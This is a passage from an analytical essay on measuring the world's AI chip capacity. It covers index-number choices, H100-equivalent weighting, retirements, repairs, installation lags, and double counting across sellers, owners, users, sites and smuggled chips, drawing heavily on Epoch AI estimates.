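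The lowest estimate of Soviet growth isn't necessarily the best one. Harrison points out that the economist Richard Moorsteen, working independently with early prices, came close to the official figure for machinery. In theory, an index should value a product that did not exist in the base period at the price at which nobody would have bought it. No one can observe that price, and it may be higher than the introduction price even after inflation. An index of AI services with 2019 as its base period would have the same problem, since no company then sold anything like a current AI agent.

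Soviet statisticians counted repairs as production too. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Official Soviet Data on Industrial Production*, reconstruct the output of repair shops within machine building and metalworking:

| Billion rubles at 1926/27 prices | 1928 | 1932 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine building and metalworking | 2.4 | 9.7 | 27.5 |
| of which repair shops | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

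Repairs made up 8% of the total in both 1928 and 1937. Output grew about 11.5-fold with or without them, so counting repairs inflated the level of output but had almost no effect on its measured growth. Counting them would have raised measured growth if repair shops had expanded faster than the rest of the industry.

By 1955 the official index for all industry stood at 2,069 (1928 = 100), or growth of 11.9% a year. Nutter and colleagues, in *Aggregative Growth Trends* (1962), used weights that moved over time and estimated growth of 6.9% a year, or about a sixfold rise instead of a 21-fold one. Nobody has a reliable breakdown of the difference. The CIA built its own index from physical quantities of goods, and it also could not separate double counting from hidden inflation.

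### Averaging, chaining and their costs

The Fisher index for American machinery between 1899 and 1939 is the square root of 1,542 × 198, or 553, which corresponds to growth of 4.4% a year. Gerschenkron, as quoted by Dikhanov, saw "nothing meaningful" in this calculation, because the prices of 1899 and 1939 belonged to two different economies and an average would only disguise the difference. On this view, an analyst should publish both 1,542 and 198.

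Later theorists asked how much the extra output was worth to its buyers. In the two-service example, someone was willing to pay 10 for the first unit of the new service, but the buyer of the hundredth may have valued it at little more than 0.5. Laspeyres values all 100 units at 10 and Paasche values them all at 0.5, so a sensible answer should lie between the two. Whelan refers readers to the economist Erwin Diewert, who in 1976 described a class of "superlative" indices that includes Fisher's. These closely approximate the theoretical measure of worth to buyers for a wide range of preferences. In a note to Landefeld and Parker, in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, Jack Triplett makes the practical argument that each year's prices are equally valid and that theory favours the geometric mean. If output grows by 20% at one year's prices and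 by 6% at the other's, the Fisher index grows by 13%.

This answer works well when the two periods are close together. It is less convincing across forty years, or in the two-service example, where one extra observation moved the Fisher figure from 4.0 to 2.9. Chaining deals with much of Gerschenkron's objection because it never compares distant price systems directly.

BEA introduced alternative measures with changing weights in April 1992, according to *Alternative Measures of Change in Real Output and Prices, 1959-92*, and published them alongside its fixed-weight figures. In 1996 it made a chained Fisher index its main measure of real output. Until then it had moved the base year forward about every five years, and each move revised past growth rates. Steindel reports that the change from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points. Landefeld and Parker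 say computers contributed significantly to one such revision.

Steindel also explains why measuring output at old prices is misleading. Suppose a factory can make either widgets or computers from the same materials and labour. Computers cost more than widgets in 1987, but by 1995 their prices are equal. If the factory switches from widgets to computers in 1995, its output measured at 1987 prices rises, although that output is worth no more than before. Some critics of the reform feared that lower growth figures would hide a high-technology boom. Steindel replied that a more recent base year would have lowered the figures anyway, and that higher growth rates are a poor reason to keep outdated prices.

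One disadvantage of chained indices is that their components no longer add up to the total. If the company in the example expresses its Fisher index in first-period money, total output rises from 110 to 441. But at first-period prices, the old service accounts for 110 of the final output and the new one for 1,000. Dividing 1,000 by 441 would give the new service a share of 227%. Whelan warns against a less obvious version of this mistake, which is to subtract real computer output from real US output. Doing so appears to show that growth without computers was 2.1% a year in 1996–98 instead of 3.8%, but the subtraction is invalid and understates growth in the rest of the economy. Totals in H100e do add up, so an analyst can break them down by company or country.

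The other disadvantage is chain drift, in which prices and quantities return to their starting values but the index does not. Suppose a cloud company sells 10 units each of two services in the first quarter, all at a price of 1. In the second quarter it halves the price of one service and sells 30 units of it. In the third quarter that service's price and sales return to their first-quarter levels. A chained Laspeyres quantity index doubles and then falls by 40%, which leaves it 20% too high.

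Fisher links cancel out in that case, but they can also drift. If customers use the discount to stock up on prepaid units, they may buy only 2 in the third quarter and then 10 again in the fourth. The three Fisher links are then 1.83, 0.36 and 1.67, and the index ends 11% above where it started. Annual links reduce the problem, because a discount and the lull after it usually fall within the same year. Directly comparing two quarters with similar prices is a useful check for drift.

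### When the reference chip matters

Total capacity in H100e avoids all of these price problems. Each chip has the same weight in every period, so Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices built on it are identical and there is no base period to choose. Using any other chip with an 8-bit rating as the reference instead of the H100 would have given the same growth rate.

When chips are weighted by speed, the choice of reference chip doesn't affect measured growth. Suppose an owner of 100 H100s (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second each) buys 100 H20s (296 trillion each). With the H100 as the reference, each H20 counts as 0.15 and capacity rises from 100 to 115. With the H20 as the reference, each H100 counts as 6.69 and capacity rises from 669 to 769. Growth is 1.15-fold in both cases because every total is divided by the reference chip's speed, and that division cancels out in the ratio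 of two totals.

The base no longer cancels if the analyst averages several specifications. Suppose the analyst wants to account for memory and scores each chip by the arithmetic mean of two ratios, one for 8-bit operations and one for memory bandwidth. The H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the H20 has 4.0.

H20 measured against the H100 = (296 / 1,979 + 4.0 / 3.35) / 2 = 0.67

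H100 measured against the H20 = (1,979 / 296 + 3.35 / 4.0) / 2 = 3.76

If the two scores were consistent, the second would be 1 / 0.67, or about 1.5. The table shows how the same purchase would look with that score.

| How the analyst scores chips | H100 as reference | H20 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations only | 100 to 115 (1.15-fold) | 669 to 769 (1.15-fold) |
| Arithmetic mean of the two ratios | 100 to 167 (1.67-fold) | 376 to 476 (1.27-fold) |
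| Geometric mean of the two ratios | 100 to 142 (1.42-fold) | 237 to 337 (1.42-fold) |

If the purchase took a year and growth continued at that rate, capacity measured by the arithmetic mean would double every 16 months with one reference chip and every 35 months with the other.

The reference chip changes measured growth because it sets how much bandwidth counts relative to arithmetic. With the H100 as the reference, one terabyte per second of bandwidth counts for as much as 591 trillion operations per second (1,979 / 3.35). With the H20, it counts for as much as 74 trillion (296 / 4.0). The new H20s add a lot of bandwidth and little arithmetic, so measured growth is faster with the H100 as the reference. If the owner had bought more chips in the existing proportions, both specifications would have grown at the same rate and the reference chip would not have mattered.

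A geometric mean solves the problem, because the reference chip's specifications again become a single number that divides every total. But a chip with a zero on any specification scores zero overall. Groq's chips, which have no separate high-bandwidth memory, would score zero in any index that included it.

Analysts can also set the exchange rate openly, using the prices that buyers pay for each feature, as in the hedonic method, or modelling a particular task, as Epoch AI does in its Inference Performance Index. Measured growth then depends on the prices or the task rather than on the reference chip. Whichever method they use, they have to convert the whole series if they later change the reference chip. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell package, a rise from 10 million to 15 million H100e equals one from 4 million to 6 million packages. If they converted only the later figure, the 50% increase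 would appear as a 40% fall, from 10 million to 6 million.

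## Counting chips that are retired, repaired or reused

A chip's weight sets how much it counts, but not how long it should be counted. Cumulative sales are enough to measure the total computing power companies have bought. To measure how much is still available, an analyst has to track chips after the sale, as owners repair, resell, reassign and eventually retire them.

### The stock identity

The working stock is all the chips that are still usable. It changes from year to year in only two ways:

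this year's stock = last year's stock + new chips − permanent retirements

| Event | New chips | Permanent retirements | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner installs a newly made chip | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A technician repairs a chip and returns it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The maker replaces a dead chip under warranty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An owner resells a working chip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An owner moves a chip from training to inference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
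| An owner scraps a chip | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Warranty replacements are easy to miscount because the maker ships another chip. Estimates based on revenue mostly avoid this error, since a free replacement brings in no money. But if the owner pays for the replacement, it looks like any other sale, and the total is right only if the analyst also subtracts the failed chip.

Suppose there are 10 million identical chips at the start of a year. Companies install 2 million new ones, and repair shops fix and return 0.5 million. No chips retire, so the stock at the end of the year is 12 million and growth is 20%. An analyst who counts the repaired chips as additions gets 12.5 million and growth of 25%, which shortens the calculated doubling time from 46 months to 37. An analyst who subtracts chips when they break but forgets to add them back after repair gets 11.5 million and growth of 15%.

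If the first mistake continues, the false entries accumulate. Suppose the true stock keeps growing by 20% a year and repair shops handle 5% of the opening stock each year. By the fifth year, the recorded stock is 15% too high and recorded growth has fallen to 22%. In the long run, recorded growth returns to the correct 20%, but the recorded stock stays 25% too high.

### What happens without retirements

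Many published totals are cumulative sales with nothing subtracted. The size of the resulting error depends on how fast sales are growing. Suppose the computing power sold grows by a factor g every year and each chip lasts exactly L years. The retired chips are then the ones sold more than L years ago. At a steady growth rate, cumulative sales L years ago were today's total divided by g to the power L, so:

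retired share of cumulative sales = g^−L

| Growth in sales per year | Chips last 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 9.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2.5-fold | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.3-fold | 59% | 46% | 35% | 21% |

The growth factor has to match the unit being counted. Chip numbers grow more slowly than computing power, so retired chips make up a larger share of a chip count than of total computing power. If chip numbers grew 1.9-fold a year and chips were retired after four years, retired chips would make up 7.7% of the count, three times the share at 2.5-fold growth.

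When growth is steady, ignoring retirements overstates the stock of chips but not its growth rate. If sales grow by 30% a year and chips last four years, cumulative sales are 54% higher than the working stock, but both grow at the same 30% a year.

When growth slows, the growth rate is wrong too. Suppose sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, reach 100 units in year 0 and then grow 1.3-fold a year. Each chip works in its year of sale and for the next three years.

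| Year | Sales | Cumulative sales | Working stock | Growth of cumulative sales | Growth of working stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 167 | 162 | 150% | 150% |
| 1 | 130 | 297 | 286 | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 169 | 466 | 439 | 57% | 53% |
| 3 | 220 | 685 | 619 | 47% | 41% |
| 4 | 286 | 971 | 804 | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 371 | 1,342 | 1,046 | 38% | 30% |

In year 4, cumulative sales are doubling every 24 months, but the working stock is doubling only every 32 months. The error in the growth rate then shrinks, while the error in the level keeps rising towards 54%. If sales stopped growing, cumulative sales would keep rising, but the working stock would level off after a few years because each new chip would only replace an old one.

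### How Epoch AI handles retirements

Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its chip sales series for simplicity. It estimates that chips typically last three to six years and acknowledges that owners may already have retired some chips from 2022. In the notes to its January 2026 trend, Epoch AI calls the effect negligible because computing power is growing far faster than it depreciates.

Its own quarterly estimates support this for now. Chips sold in 2022 come to about 283,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Chips sold in 2023 add another 1.3 million. Even if none of the chips from either year still worked, they would make up only about 8% of the cumulative total. Retirements distort the growth rates that Epoch AI publishes even less, because those rates are based on quarterly sales, which retirements don't reduce.

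In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the working stock of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, subtracting failed chips. It assumed an average lifespan of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two-thirds of the chips would last between 3.5 and 6.5 years. The estimated stock could perform about 4 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, the capacity of the older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell by 0.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, while Hopper capacity rose by 16 × 10²⁰.

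Epoch AI then tested other average lifespans. Three years lowered the estimated stock to 3 × 10²¹, and nine years left it at 4 × 10²¹. The estimate grew 2.3-fold a year in both cases, as the formula predicts for steady growth.

The spread of lifespans also affects the retired share. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the share would be 1.6% if every chip lasted exactly five years. If lifespans vary, some chips are retired early, and these come from recent, much larger batches. A bell-shaped spread with standard deviation s multiplies the share by e^((s × ln g)² / 2). For s = 1.5 years, this factor is 2.2, which raises the share to 3.4%.

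Retirements matter more when an analyst works backwards from a fleet's size to its purchases. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, reported 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022 and 70 a year later. In its estimates of who owns AI chips, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave had retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs during 2023, which freed about 5 megawatts. Rearranging the identity gives:

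new capacity = 70 − 10 + 5 = 65 megawatts

At 1,472 watts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, that is about 44,200 H100s. Without retirements, the result would be 60 megawatts, or 40,800 H100s. CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs in total, which fits the estimate with retirements better. Half of the old fleet plus 44,200 H100s comes to 52,700, whereas the whole old fleet plus 40,800 would be 57,800. This check depends on the watts-per-GPU figure, which Epoch AI derived from CoreWeave's 2024 disclosures.

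### How long chips last physically

Epoch AI's five-year average is roughly the geometric mean of two very different figures. One comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Over six years, each GPU failed on average once every 2.9 years. The other comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model, during which 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days:

16,384 × 54 / 268 = 3,301 days, or about 9 years between failures per GPU

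Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on how long chips last, because technicians can often get a failed GPU working again. A failure followed by a repair leaves the chip count in the stock identity unchanged.

Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* describes survival data from the same Titan machine. In the best-cooled section of the cabinets, over 95% of GPUs survived three years. Six-year survival there ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to a little over 60% in the warmest. If each GPU had failed at a constant rate of once per 2.9 years and every failure had been fatal, only about 36% would have survived three years. GPUs in warmer sections did worse, so cooling explains part of the gap, but many of the recorded failures were probably repairable.

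The news site SpaceDaily quotes an annual failure rate of 9% from Meta's study. Epoch AI's figure of nine years between failures implies a similar rate of 11%. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, 75% of chips would still work after three years at a 9% annual rate. But Meta's run lasted less than two months, which is too short to show whether H100s fail more often as they age.

Goedecke traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to a pseudonymous Twitter post. The post quoted an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview, where experts who sound confident get more work. Google, however, has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These statements are also weak evidence about average chip lifespan, because the old TPUs may be the few still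 working from a much larger batch, and a server can stay in service while technicians replace its GPUs.

### Depreciation and economic life

Companies spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts. This depreciation period is an unreliable measure of the chip's lifespan because a company can change it without changing its hardware. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon lengthened the period for its servers from three years to four in January 2020. An analyst who used this period as the lifespan would have recorded a one-third increase, although the servers were the same.

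SpaceDaily reports that in November 2025 Nvidia defended the industry's usual estimate that chips have a useful life of four to six years. The investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, put the realistic figure at two or three. A chip that cost $25,000 adds about $4,200 a year to expenses if its cost is spread over six years, but about $8,300 if it is spread over three.

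In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), Kshirsagar makes the case that AI chips have a short useful life. Nvidia had argued that older chips move on to less demanding buyers, which would support their value. Kshirsagar replies that Nvidia's sales have outgrown this group, and that each new generation lowers what anyone will pay for the previous one. The hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 to about $2.10 in December 2025, and an A100 rented for $1.35. In his view, these rents barely covered the cost of running the chips.

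But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI also assumes that CoreWeave will retire nothing in 2026, because demand for older GPUs is still strong. The price increase weakens Kshirsagar's forecast, but one year of scarcity isn't enough to establish what a six-year-old chip will be worth.

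For an index of installed chips, a chip's value matters less than whether its owner keeps it running. An owner who can rent out a chip for slightly more than it costs to run has a reason to keep it on, even if the rent is a poor return on the purchase price. Princeton CITP accepts that old chips will find buyers, but not at prices that justify five- or six-year depreciation schedules. One can therefore agree with Kshirsagar about the accounting and still count the chips for six years.

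The exception is a data center that has run out of power. Goedecke roughly estimates that Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A site with power for 100 A100s could run 50 B100s instead, raising its capacity from 100 to 250 A100-equivalents. An analyst who adds the new chips without removing the old ones will report 350, which is 40% too high. But if the owner sells the A100s and they run somewhere else, 350 is the correct figure for a worldwide count. Titan's operators made a similar replacement in 2019, when they shut down a usable machine in favour of a more efficient successor.

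### Resale, repair and changes of use

Resale changes who owns a chip but not how many exist. The industry site Hashrate Index reports that used H100s sold for up to $50,000 in mid-2024 and that prices fell sharply once supply recovered. Epoch AI estimates that new Hopper chips sold for an average of $28,200 that year. The high resale prices show demand for used chips but don't measure how many were resold.

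An analyst who adds up chips from announcements of new computing clusters can count a resold chip twice, once in its first cluster and again in its second. Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate relied partly on such announcements. To put an upper limit on the error, Epoch assumed that GPUs stay in their first data center for three years. With growth of 2.3-fold a year, chips at least that old make up 1/2.3³, or about a twelfth, of the cumulative total, so second-hand chips should add less than that. This is the retirement formula with the time to resale in place of the lifespan. With growth of only 1.3-fold a year, the limit would be 46%.

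In China, export controls give owners an extra reason to repair chips. Someone who holds a smuggled H100 probably can't return it to Nvidia for a replacement, and a new one is hard to get. Repairs may keep chips in use longer there than elsewhere, which would reduce the number retired without adding to the number of new chips. Repair counts could also help an analyst estimate how many chips are in use. If workshops fixed 1,000 of these GPUs a month and 9% to 11% of them failed each year, the fleet would be about 110,000 to 130,000, or larger if some failures never reached a workshop.

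Owners also move chips from training to inference. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for frontier training, defined as training a model that is among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that were no longer used this way, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

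That figure shouldn't be used as L in the retirement formula, because the chips stay in use after their last frontier run and many owners bought theirs long after the design came out. When chips move from training to inference, an index of only training capacity has to remove them, and an index of inference capacity has to add them. If only the inference index is updated, the sum of the two will count the chips twice.

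### From sale to operation

A chip maker records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a server manufacturer. Someone then has to build the server, ship it and install it in a data center with enough power. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to start running, only the 16 million or so H100e sold by the end of September were running at the end of the year. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

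The calculation resembles the one for retirements. With a lag of d years:

operating share of cumulative sales = g^−d

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. With g = 3, the operating share is 76% with a one-quarter lag and 58% with a two-quarter lag. These shares give 15.2 and 11.5 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's figures. The next table compares the part of cumulative sales not yet running with the part already retired.

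| Growth per year | Not yet running, with a one-quarter lag | Retired, with a four-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 26% | 0.8% |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 2.6% |
| 1.3-fold | 6% | 35% |

Because the market is growing fast, the lag before new chips start running affects estimates of how much compute was running in 2025 far more than retirements do. If growth slows to 1.3-fold a year, retirements will matter more.

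There is little direct evidence on the lag. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a range of half a quarter to two quarters. Lags can also lengthen across the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. If such delays continue for long, they reduce sales, because companies stop buying chips they can't install.

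Some company figures don't make clear what stage a chip has reached. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a quarter's sales. A count based on factory output would include the finished chips in that inventory, although Nvidia had not sold them.

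Applying a single lag to all chips can also give the wrong operating share. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If cumulative sales triple every year, a uniform one-year lag would put the operating share at 33%. The correct share is 56%, because a third of all chips start almost immediately and a third of the remainder were sold more than a year ago.

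A constant lag doesn't affect growth while sales grow steadily. When Epoch AI varied the lag in its February 2025 estimate from one month to six, growth stayed between 2.3- and 2.4-fold a year. If the lag changes over time, though, operating capacity grows at a different rate from cumulative sales. For example, if cumulative sales triple in a year while the lag falls from two quarters to one, operating capacity grows 3.9-fold rather than threefold.

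The share of chips in operation can also change while the lag stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Meta owned grew 2.8-fold, from 0.83 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 2.31 million a year later. Those in operation grew 3.1-fold, from 0.56 million to 1.72 million, because recent purchases that had not yet started work made up a larger share of Meta's chips at the end of 2024 than a year later.

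## Counting the same compute under sellers, owners, users and sites

Meta owns most of the chips it runs, but OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing capacity. The same chip can therefore appear in several companies' figures, and an analyst who adds those figures up will count it more than once, even if each one is correct.

### One batch of chips in four datasets

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI estimates that its first site, in Abilene, Texas, held about 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs by September 2025.

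| Dataset | Entry for this batch | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Nvidia | 100,000 |
| Owners | Oracle | 100,000 |
| Users | OpenAI | 100,000 |
| Sites | Stargate Abilene | 100,000 |
| Sum of the four | | 400,000 |

The real capacity is 250,000 H100e, but the sum would be 1 million. Including a list of landlords would add another 100,000 chips, because the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site.

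Epoch AI publishes a separate dataset for each of these four views. The newest, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026), covers five leading AI developers. Together they used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Those chips are already among the roughly 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Mixing counts by seller, owner, user and site can also create false growth. Suppose an analyst counts 100 units of capacity from sales in one year. The next year, sales bring the total to 250, and the analyst adds 75 from a new list of users, although the sales total already includes them. Recorded growth is then 3.25-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

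To avoid double counting, analysts should choose one view (sellers, owners, users or sites), make its categories mutually exclusive, and make them sum to an independently estimated total. Epoch AI's ownership data mostly work this way. Epoch AI estimates the total for Nvidia chips from Nvidia's revenue, then divides it among owners. In one quarter, Nvidia said that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over 50% of data center revenue, so Epoch AI lowered its estimates for all five until they summed to 53%.

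Large cloud companies pay less per chip than other buyers, so their share of chips is higher than their share of spending. If they account for half of the spending and get a 10% discount, Epoch AI's formula raises their chip count by about 5.6%, from 50% of the total to 52.8%. The analyst must then lower everyone else's share to 47.2%, or the shares will add up to 102.8%.

The categories in company reports often overlap. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects that governments outside the US promote, made up about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. But companies own most of these projects, and many of the owners are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Adding the totals for sovereign AI and neoclouds would therefore count the chips in neocloud-owned sovereign projects twice.

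Google's business units overlap in the same way. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, accounts for 46% of the company's operating AI compute. Together they seem to leave only 4% for search, advertising and everything else. But part of DeepMind's share is inside the cloud business, which runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers. Epoch AI's central estimates give four exclusive categories:

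| Use of Google's AI compute | Share |
|---|---|
| DeepMind models and research, outside the cloud business | 28.5% |
| DeepMind models, within the cloud business | 17.5% |
| Other cloud customers and models | 32.5% |
| Search, advertising and other internal uses | 21.5% |

Lists of sites can also count the same compute twice, because they may include both a campus and its buildings, or both a building and an operator that leases space in it. The directory Data Center Map links each such record to a "parent" and counts only records without a parent as separate locations, according to its *About our Data* page. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, into one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator. Even without duplicates, a list can't provide a world total if many sites are missing. Epoch AI's list covers an estimated 30% to 79% of the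 world's AI compute (90% range).

### The Oracle correction

Most ownership datasets end with a category for everyone the analyst has not listed:

Other = independent total − sum of the named owners

On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in this subtraction. Oracle had its own entry, but the analysts had not properly subtracted its Nvidia chips from "Other". This inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%.

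Suppose the true total is 20 million H100e, Oracle owns 1 million and the other named owners have 14 million, so "Other" should be 5 million. If the analyst forgets to subtract Oracle, "Other" becomes 6 million, and the categories sum to 14 + 1 + 6 = 21 million.

This mistake is easy to make because giving an owner its own entry requires two changes, and the dataset looks complete after the first. It is also hard to notice because nobody has a full breakdown of "Other", so 6 million looks as plausible as 5 million. If the analyst calculates the world total by adding up the categories, the total will always match them. Comparing that sum with the separate sales total does reveal the error, and Epoch AI's correction made the two match again.

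The error probably had little effect on measured growth. If the error was 0.25 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 1 million a year later, a threefold rise in the true total would have appeared as 3.03-fold. But correcting only the figures after a certain date would have produced a false fall of about 5% at that date.

A residual category also absorbs the errors in all the other categories. In the example, overestimating Microsoft's chips by 0.5 million would leave the world total unchanged but make "Other" 10% too small. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Elon Musk's xAI mainly on data centers already in operation, so chips that xAI has received but not yet switched on may be counted under "Other". The growth of "Other" is therefore poor evidence about small cloud companies.

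### Rented chips and joint ventures

Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company in its ownership data. To move from owners to users, an analyst can adjust each company's total:

capacity used = capacity owned + capacity rented from others − capacity rented out

Every rental appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total across all companies doesn't change.

By mid-2026, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, owned about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites near Memphis. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Leaving out the Colossus 2 rental, SpaceX's own lab had about 1.12 million H100e and Anthropic had 280,000, which still add up to 1.4 million. Adding Anthropic's 280,000 to SpaceX's full 1.4 million would count Colossus 1 twice and give 1.68 million.

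The formula also works when a company rents out capacity it has rented, as Microsoft does with some capacity from neoclouds. Suppose a neocloud owns 100 units and rents them to Microsoft, which rents them to an AI developer. The neocloud uses 100 − 100 = 0, Microsoft uses 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and the developer uses 100. An analyst who adds up the capacity "available" to each company would report 300.

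Owned and used capacity can be compared only if both are counted at the same stage. At the end of 2025, Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100e, but only about 3.42 million were running, of which DeepMind used 1.58 million. The difference of 3.4 million H100e between Google's holdings and DeepMind's use therefore includes about 1.56 million that were not yet running.

Nvidia's cloud division reportedly rents capacity from Oracle and neoclouds, which buy their chips from Nvidia. Those chips entered the sales total when Nvidia sold them, and Oracle or a neocloud still owns them, so Nvidia should appear only as a user. Adding "Nvidia's own compute" to sales would count them twice. Chips that Nvidia made and kept would be missing from sales, but Epoch AI knows of no large fleet of this kind.

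For joint ventures, an analyst can assign all the chips to the controlling company or divide them by ownership stake. Epoch AI assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it, because the dataset is meant to show who controls compute. Either method gives the right total. Assigning all of the site's first 110,000 GPUs to both xAI and an investor would count about 278,000 H100e as 556,000.

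### Models that cloud companies host

Customers can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from cloud companies as well as from the developers. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and sells access to them. It is debatable whether those servers count as OpenAI's compute. OpenAI has earned money from them, but it may not be able to reassign them to research. Epoch AI says that including or excluding such servers could change its estimates for the two developers by around 10–25%.

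Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and records all the revenue as its own, so its total includes that compute. OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind its sales of this kind, and before 2026 recorded only 20% of the revenue. OpenAI's total comes from the company's own power figures and probably leaves this compute out. Including it would add at most about 25% to OpenAI's total. Such compute makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

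| Treatment of partner-hosted models, end of 2025 | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | OpenAI relative to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own accounts | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.5 times |
| Included for both | up to 2.18 | 1.19 | up to 1.8 times |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 | 1.07 | 1.6 times |

OpenAI's lead is smallest under the published treatment because that treatment includes the disputed compute only for Anthropic. Including it for both companies or for neither would be better for comparing them.

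The 10% for Anthropic is uncertain. Epoch AI starts from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue in 2025. If that was 20% to 40% of the revenue from partner-hosted sales, those sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI assumes roughly $1 billion to get 10%. At $1.8 billion, the same reasoning would give about 18%.

Changing how Microsoft's servers are counted partway through a series would distort OpenAI's measured growth. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e. Adding 25% for Microsoft's servers only at the end of the year would raise this to 5.6-fold. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue from these servers, but this did not change the number of chips.

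### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e of Nvidia chips (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's compute. Adding it to the world total would usually count the chips twice, because Nvidia sold them before anyone smuggled them, so a total based on its revenue already includes them.

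In an ownership dataset, smuggled chips have to move from one category to another. Epoch AI assumes that they did not come from the holdings of Nvidia's largest customers, since most seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they have to be subtracted from "Other". If "Other" is 5 million H100e, it falls to 4.34 million, a new category for smuggled chips in China gets 0.66 million, and the total is unchanged.

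According to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China, the count should be 86,000 for Megaspeed and 50,000 for China. An analyst who adds the 50,000 to China's count but leaves Megaspeed's at 136,000 will count them twice and report a total of 186,000 instead of 136,000.

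Double counting can also occur within an estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI estimated 530,000 H100e from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and 700,000 from evidence of sales inside China. Each smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and reach a buyer, so these are two estimates of the same quantity. Epoch AI combined them in a weighted blend instead of adding them, which would have given 1.23 million.

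Individual smuggling cases may overlap too. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of banned chips reached Chinese buyers between April and July 2025. US prosecutors separately accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The newspaper found many Supermicro servers on the Chinese market, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many came from the alleged scheme. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also infers $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia from trade data, and that figure may include some of the same chips.

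Some estimates for China also include chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese users reach remotely through the cloud. This is a reasonable measure of what China can use, but foreign companies own many of those remote chips, so adding the 2.8 million to the holdings of American cloud companies would count some chips twice.

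### Announced gigawatts

Companies usually announce data centers in gigawatts of electrical power, often before anyone has chosen the chips. In 2025, several announcements covered the same planned capacity:

| Announcement | Gigawatts | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
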